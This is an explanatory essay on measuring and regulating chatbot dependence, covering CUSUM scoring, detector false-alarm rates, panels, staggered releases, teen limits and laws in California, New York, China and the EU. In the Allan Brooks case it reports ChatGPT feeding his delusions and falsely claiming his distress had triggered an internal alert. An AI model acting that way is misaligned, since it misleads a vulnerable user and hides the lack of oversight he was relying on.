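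Each of these harms needs its own measure, because one can lessen while another worsens. If a patient stopped using a chatbot after becoming convinced it was spying on them, their score on a scale of compulsive use would improve even though their condition had worsened.

### A disorder in the user or a hazard in the product

Treating the problem as a disorder in the user is useful in a clinic. A person who has lost a job over chatbot use needs help whatever the cause, and requiring impairment keeps healthy people who use AI heavily from being diagnosed with a disorder. But diagnostic criteria are a poor basis for a developer's rules, because nobody meets them until the damage is significant, and they don't identify what the developer should change.

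A hazard definition would apply to a feature rather than a person, as in the earlier comparison between two games. A feature would be hazardous if people who have it suffer a specific harm more often than similar people who don't. Nobody would need a diagnosis, and lost skill could count as a harm as much as compulsive use.

Several writers place at least some responsibility on design. UBC Applied Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports research suggesting that chatbot design could be partly to blame for addictive use. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* quotes researchers who say designers have a responsibility to protect teenagers. A Psychiatric Times (2025) commentary compares free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples, though it concedes that many people use drugs without becoming addicted.

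There is little evidence about which chatbot features contribute to problematic use. Vasiliu's review lists four possibilities: unpredictable answers, instant replies, notifications, and agreeable or empathetic responses. Their effect on the brain's reward system is a hypothesis, and instant replies are also a large part of what makes an assistant useful.

Two cases in the review suggest that a chatbot's features matter. In the first, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users on a Reddit forum expressed grief and anger that resembled withdrawal. In the second, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and excluded romance, and he gradually improved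 over the next ten days. One case can't prove that the new characters helped, but the treatment changed how the chatbot behaved without requiring him to stop using it.

The Replika case also shows that removing a feature can hurt people who rely on it. A change to a product affects every user, including those who benefit, so the warning about excessive regulation applies even more to hazards than to diagnoses. Peanuts, for example, are harmless to most people and deadly to a few, and regulators generally require labels rather than bans.

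The hazard definition is still the better choice for a developer's rules, because the developer controls the product and can seldom examine the user. The definition should keep ICD-11's requirement of significant impairment, or require an equally concrete harm such as a failed skills test. Otherwise, a developer could classify a feature as hazardous merely because it led people to use the product more, as most improvements do.

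## Monitoring users and limiting use

A developer has to observe users as well as replies, because whether a chatbot feature is hazardous depends on what happens to the people who use it. The developer can keep a running score for each account, survey volunteers and link their answers to their logs, or compare large groups of users before and after a model changes. If it finds a problem, it can limit how long or at what hours people can use the product. California, New York and China already require some measures of this kind.

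### A running score for each account

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) analyzes a month of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, using more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when Adler applied them to the transcripts. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert.

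Counting flags per account would probably have caught this case. It wouldn't catch the weekly quarrel, because none of its messages would be flagged. For that, a developer would need to score a pattern of use, such as how many evenings a week a user asks for reassurance.

Factories have long used a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Applied to a chatbot account, the formula would be

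*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the score for week *t*, *k* is an allowance that the system subtracts every week, and *S* is the running sum, which starts at zero and can't go below it. The system raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose a user normally asks for reassurance on two evenings a week, and the developer wants to notice a lasting rise to four. A common choice for *k* is the midpoint, 3. With *h* set at 5, seven weeks might go like this:

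| Week | Evenings (*x*) | *x* − 3 | Running sum (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

No single week here looks alarming. If someone had one bad week with seven such evenings and then returned to two a week, the sum would reach 4 and fall back to zero over the next four weeks without triggering an alarm.

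A higher limit means fewer false alarms but longer delays. If a user jumps to five evenings a week and stays there, the alarm goes off in the third week if *h* is 5 and in the sixth if *h* is 10. It never goes off for a user who stays at exactly three evenings a week.

Choosing a normal level is harder. If the developer keeps updating it from recent weeks, a slow rise becomes part of the normal level. If the developer bases it only on the user's first month, the system will miss someone like Ben, the lonely user in the earlier example, who wrote every evening from the start. Comparing him with the average user would catch his heavy use, but would also flag many people who are merely unusual.

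CUSUM does have a privacy advantage, because the system needs to store only one number per account and can discard each week's messages after scoring them. But a classifier still has to process the messages, and a dependence score attached to someone's name is sensitive even without the conversations behind it.

### What to count

Session length may be a poor choice for the weekly score. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of their own AI dependence, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may be better signs of dependence. Participants who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and only five of them reported using chatbots for companionship. Participants' own reports of dependence didn't match existing dependence scales well, and it isn't clear which is wrong. Still, CUSUM is well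 suited to tracking changes in use.

The content of messages can add information. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyzes conversations with AI companions and finds that emotional dependence was one of the things that most often occurred alongside harm to the relationship. One participant reproached a companion for no longer sending gifts, flowers and poems. Another felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A classifier could learn to recognize that sentence, but the person may have had no one else before installing the app. Users who make no such statements are a bigger problem because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, their silence doesn't show that they are well.

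### One million users

As with the forecasts of failing conversations, most alarms will be false if the problem is rare. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15 percent of them have the problem, which is OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of those people (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Nobody has published such figures for a detector of dependence, and these are probably generous.

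| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the problem | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12 percent of the alarms (1,350 out of 11,335) are correct. For half to be correct, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.87 percent.

False alarms also add up over time. If errors were independent from week to week, the chance that an unaffected user would go a year without one would be 0.99⁵², or 59 percent. The detector would therefore wrongly flag about 41 percent of unaffected users, roughly 406,000 people, at least once.

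Errors probably aren't independent. A novelist who drafts love scenes with a chatbot, for example, may set off the detector every week. In the extreme case, the same 9,985 people would get all the false alarms every week. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged than if errors were independent, but each of them would have a record that looked like strong evidence.

This difference determines whether waiting for a second alarm helps. Suppose problems last at least two weeks and the developer acts only when the detector flags a user two weeks in a row. If the detector's errors are independent from week to week, 1,215 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain, so 92 percent of the alarms would be right. If it makes the same mistakes every week, the second week adds no information and only 12 percent of the alarms would be right, as before. A running sum has the same weakness, because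 an error repeated every week raises the sum just as a lasting problem would.

A developer can find out which situation it is in by interviewing a random sample of users, both flagged and unflagged. Without the unflagged users, it can't estimate how many cases the detector misses.

### Who should see an alarm

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each alarm. The mildest response is to alert only the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues propose adapting models in real time when a measure crosses a critical threshold, for instance by changing the standing instructions. The assistant might then ask a user who has written every night whether they have seen any friends lately, so a false alarm would lead only to a slightly odd question.

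A larger change in manner could hurt users, however. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when their AI companions got a personality update. An assistant that suddenly became distant because of an alarm would put the users most attached to it through a similar change, without explaining why.

The developer could instead tell the user how often they chat, for example "You have chatted on 27 of the last 30 evenings." The user can check and interpret that count. A message such as "you may be dependent" is closer to a diagnosis, and under the assumptions above it would be wrong in about 88 percent of cases. The count seems better for most purposes. Users can act on it, or ignore it if they have an ordinary reason for the pattern, such as working night shifts or writing a novel.

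Human review would be expensive. At the rate in the table, a service with 800 million weekly users would produce about 9 million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who have no problem.

OpenAI already uses human review for a narrower purpose. According to The Next Web, full-time OpenAI employees check all flagged content before the company alerts a teenager's parents, which it aims to do within an hour. The alerts cover acute dangers, such as signs of an eating disorder. Speed matters much less for a dependence that has grown over months, so there is time to speak to the teenager first. An immediate message to a parent could also lead the teenager to switch to a chatbot that doesn't alert parents.

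Outside such emergencies, an alarm about dependence probably shouldn't go to anyone but the user unless the user agrees. An employer or insurer could misuse the score, and errors would repeatedly affect the same people and may affect some groups more than others. Mitchell and colleagues warn that attempts to turn psychological scales into automatic measures have a Western bias, so a detector might mistake behavior that is ordinary in another culture for a symptom.

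They also recommend technical protections, such as analyzing conversations without collecting them in one place or adding random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise protects individuals while leaving averages usable, so it works well for measuring a whole population but is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular person needs help.

### Panels of volunteers

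A panel is a group of users who agree to answer the same questions every few months and to let researchers link the answers to their logs. Researchers can use a panel to detect harms that leave no trace in a conversation. They can ask members how often they see friends and give them the tests for lost skill and narrowed belief described earlier.

The American trial in which people gave up AI used many of these methods. Zhao and colleagues surveyed participants five times during the study, sent short questionnaires on most other days, and followed up two weeks later. Of the 442 paid volunteers who answered the follow-up, 326 chose to share records of how many messages they sent and how long they spent on ChatGPT. About a quarter did not share even these records, which left out the content of their chats.

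People who agree to have their chats analyzed may differ from those who refuse, and Mitchell and colleagues note that participants may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are watching. For long studies, they favor dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they have agreed to during the study. For example, someone who joined while chatting about recipes may feel differently about sharing their chats after a divorce.

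A random panel is also inefficient for studying rare problems. Out of 10,000 members, only about 15 would show heightened attachment in a given week. An account score could help find such users despite its false alarms. Among 1,000 flagged users, about 119 would have the problem, compared with one or two among 1,000 users chosen at random. Researchers could invite both flagged and randomly chosen users, then give the flagged ones less weight because they make up only about 1.1 percent of all users. So that an invitation doesn't imply a diagnosis, researchers could truthfully explain that they invite people with many different patterns of use.

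This seems a better use of an unreliable score than warning people or restricting their accounts. A person flagged by mistake only receives an invitation they can decline, and the answers show how often the score is right.

A panel can be independent of any company. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems through which people can donate anonymized conversations to researchers, though companies still hold most of the data. An independent panel could also follow people who move between several chatbots, which no single company can do with its own logs.

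### Comparing groups around a model change

Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement is a chance to learn how the change affects people. The simplest method is to compare users before and after, but too much else changes at the same time to isolate the model's effect. If average loneliness on a 100-point scale rises from 40 to 43 in the month after a December release, the cause may be the new model or the time of year.

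A staggered release solves most of this problem. If a random half of users gets the new model a month early and the other half's loneliness rises from 40 to 42 over the same month, the estimated effect of the new model is 1 point, not 3. That estimate still combines the effect of the new model's qualities with the effect of losing the old one. The grief that Boles describes could make a healthier model look harmful in its first weeks, so the comparison should run long enough for that grief to fade.

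Group comparisons can detect a change without identifying anyone it affects, but they need far more users when the detector is imperfect. Suppose the new model raises the share of attached users from 0.15 to 0.18 percent, and each group has 500,000 people. The groups would then have about 750 and 900 attached users. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 41, so a perfect detector would clearly show the difference of 150. The detector described above would flag about 5,668 people in one group and 5,801 in the other. The difference shrinks to about 134, while the typical chance difference grows to about 107, so the effect is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 5 million people in each group, the effect would be clear again.

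Monitoring more users won't fix a detector that reacts to the model's style. If the new model's phrasing raised the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 1.03 percent, it would add about 150 flags per 500,000 users, which is more than the real effect. The developer can guard against this by using the detector only on the users' messages, though people also adapt their writing to the assistant's. It is safer to ask a random sample from both groups how they are doing.

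### Break reminders, quiet hours and study hours

OpenAI introduced several limits in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens. According to The Next Web, teenagers get break reminders more often than adults do, and the reminders stress that ChatGPT is an AI and that nobody has to answer it right away. Teenagers or parents can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and study hours, when a mode that asks guiding questions is on by default.

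These features limit different kinds of exposure. A break reminder lets the user decide whether to stop. Quiet hours block use for a set period, so they are well suited to protecting sleep. Study hours change what a teenager gets from the chatbot but don't reduce use. OpenAI has also added reminders that redirect a teenager who seems to be skipping the work of an assignment. This is the only part of the package aimed at loss of skill. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told reporters that randomized trials of the study mode had found gains in performance, but declined to give figures.

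The protections for teenagers depend on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. It places people in the teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system predicts that they are under 18. OpenAI has not published how accurate the system is or how many teenagers manage to leave the teenage version.

A reminder based on session length also misses regular short use. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes every evening accumulates about 120 hours in a year without a single long session. If frequency is a better sign of dependence than session length, as *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests, a weekly summary would be more useful than a timer.

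### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one.

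The operator must also show users it knows to be minors a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, suggesting a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. The law doesn't define how long a pause has to be before the count starts again. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, but they don't have to report how users are doing. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

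California's definition therefore recognizes a relationship that lasts across sessions, but its duties cover only replies and single sessions.

New York's law on AI companions protects adults as well. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that the user is not communicating with a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The law doesn't require advice to take a break. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. Users can't sue under the law, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

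China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go further. The law firm City-Yuwa's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) gives the full text in Japanese. Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. Article 14 bars them from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

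Article 18 requires the provider to remind the user, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time. Separately, when the provider notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user, in a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. The second requirement is the only duty in these American and Chinese laws to respond to a pattern in one person's use.

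The text doesn't define dependence or explain how a provider should detect it. A provider could use a running score, a questionnaire or a keyword, and these methods would have very different error rates. The required response is modest, since most people with an AI companion already know it is an AI. In emergencies, by contrast, Article 13 requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

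Large providers must also submit safety assessments that cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. These figures measure exposure. The assessments must also cover the handling of extreme distress, but not users' loneliness or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which equals two days of penalties at New York's maximum rate. A much more serious threat is that the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

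China's rules exclude work assistants, educational services and similar services, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The participants who became less lonely when they gave up AI had mostly used it for such everyday tasks, so the rules would not cover the harm that Zhao and colleagues may have found.

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, so as of early December this duty does not yet bind ChatGPT but soon will.

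This is the closest any of these laws comes to regulating harm across a population, because it applies to the service as a whole and doesn't depend on finding a bad reply or a long session. The panels and group comparisons described above would fit it, but it doesn't require them, and a company could try to satisfy it with tests of single replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. One may be how much weight a risk assessment for a service classed as a search engine should give to a user who talks to it about a divorce every night.

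| Law | One reply | One session | A pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No duty |
| New York | Response to suicidal statements | Notice that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | No duty |
| China | Harmful content; response to extreme distress | Reminder every two hours | Ban on inducing dependence; reminder when the provider notices it |
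| EU duty on systemic risk | No specific rule | No specific rule | Assessment and reduction of risks across all users |

Ben, who writes for a few minutes every evening, would never see a break reminder under any of these laws. In New York, he would see a daily notice that he isn't talking to a person.

### Time limits on games

Governments have tried much stricter limits on video games. In November 2019, China restricted people under 18 to an hour and a half of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts over the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the change. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

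In an average week, heavy play occurred on 0.77 percent of accounts before the limits and 0.88 percent afterwards. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the limits, well below the doubling that the researchers had set in advance as practically important. Average play per account also rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

The increase in heavy play does not show that the limits made people play more, because heavy play rose by a similar or greater amount over the same period in several other countries, including Russia and Australia. The result also depends on which weeks one compares. Heavy play in each of the first six weeks under the limits was slightly lower than in the last week before them, and most of the increase came from late December onwards.

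A more serious limitation for judging a rule about children is that the study's main comparison covers accounts in general, most of which may belong to adults. If minors held a tenth of the heavily used accounts and the rule had stopped all of them, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77 to about 0.69 percent, which is less than it ordinarily changed from week to week. The data are strong evidence that the limits did not greatly reduce heavy gaming overall, but much weaker evidence that they failed among minors.

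A stricter rule had no visible effect on the totals either. In September 2021, China limited minors' play to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The share of all accounts with heavy play rose from 0.44 percent in the 11 weeks before to 0.59 percent in the 11 weeks after.

If the limits did fail, evasion is a likely reason. Minors could borrow an adult's account, disguise their location or switch to games that ignored the rules. Players creating extra accounts might install more games, so Zendle and colleagues checked installations and found that they fell from 1.40 billion to 1.30 billion. Borrowing a parent's existing account would not show up in that count.

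South Korea had a narrower rule, often called the Cinderella law and since repealed. From 2011 to 2021, it barred online game companies from serving people under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey answers suggesting that the law did not reduce playing time, though people estimate their own playing time badly. Total playing time is also an imperfect test of a night-time ban, since a child who moved two hours of play from 1 a.m. to 5 p.m. would sleep more without playing less.

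A limit on chatbots would be even easier to evade. When quiet hours begin in ChatGPT, a teenager can open another company's chatbot, which may have fewer protections. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI services to keep adults from using them, even though the adults had volunteered.

### Whether reminders help

No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders or "not human" notices reduce dependence on chatbots. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, reviewed the case for such notices in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that mandatory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

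Their main objection is that lawmakers seem to have based the notices on the assumption that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not currently support this. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge them or spread gossip. The notice would remind these people of why they chose a chatbot. It could also hurt someone who feels that a machine is all they have.

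This argument is about probable effects, and the two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, according to MSUToday (2026). Their criticism also applies less to advice to take a break, which doesn't depend on the user being confused. California's notice combines the two messages, so a study of it could not separate their effects. A company could separate them by randomly showing some users only the advice, some only the statement that the chatbot is an AI, and some both, then asking all of them about their friendships and sleep a few months later.

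The best evidence that using AI less can help comes from a trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people agreed to give up AI for two weeks in return for payment, and software enforced the agreement. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The trial offers little reason to expect the same result from a pop-up, a far weaker intervention that a user can close in a second.
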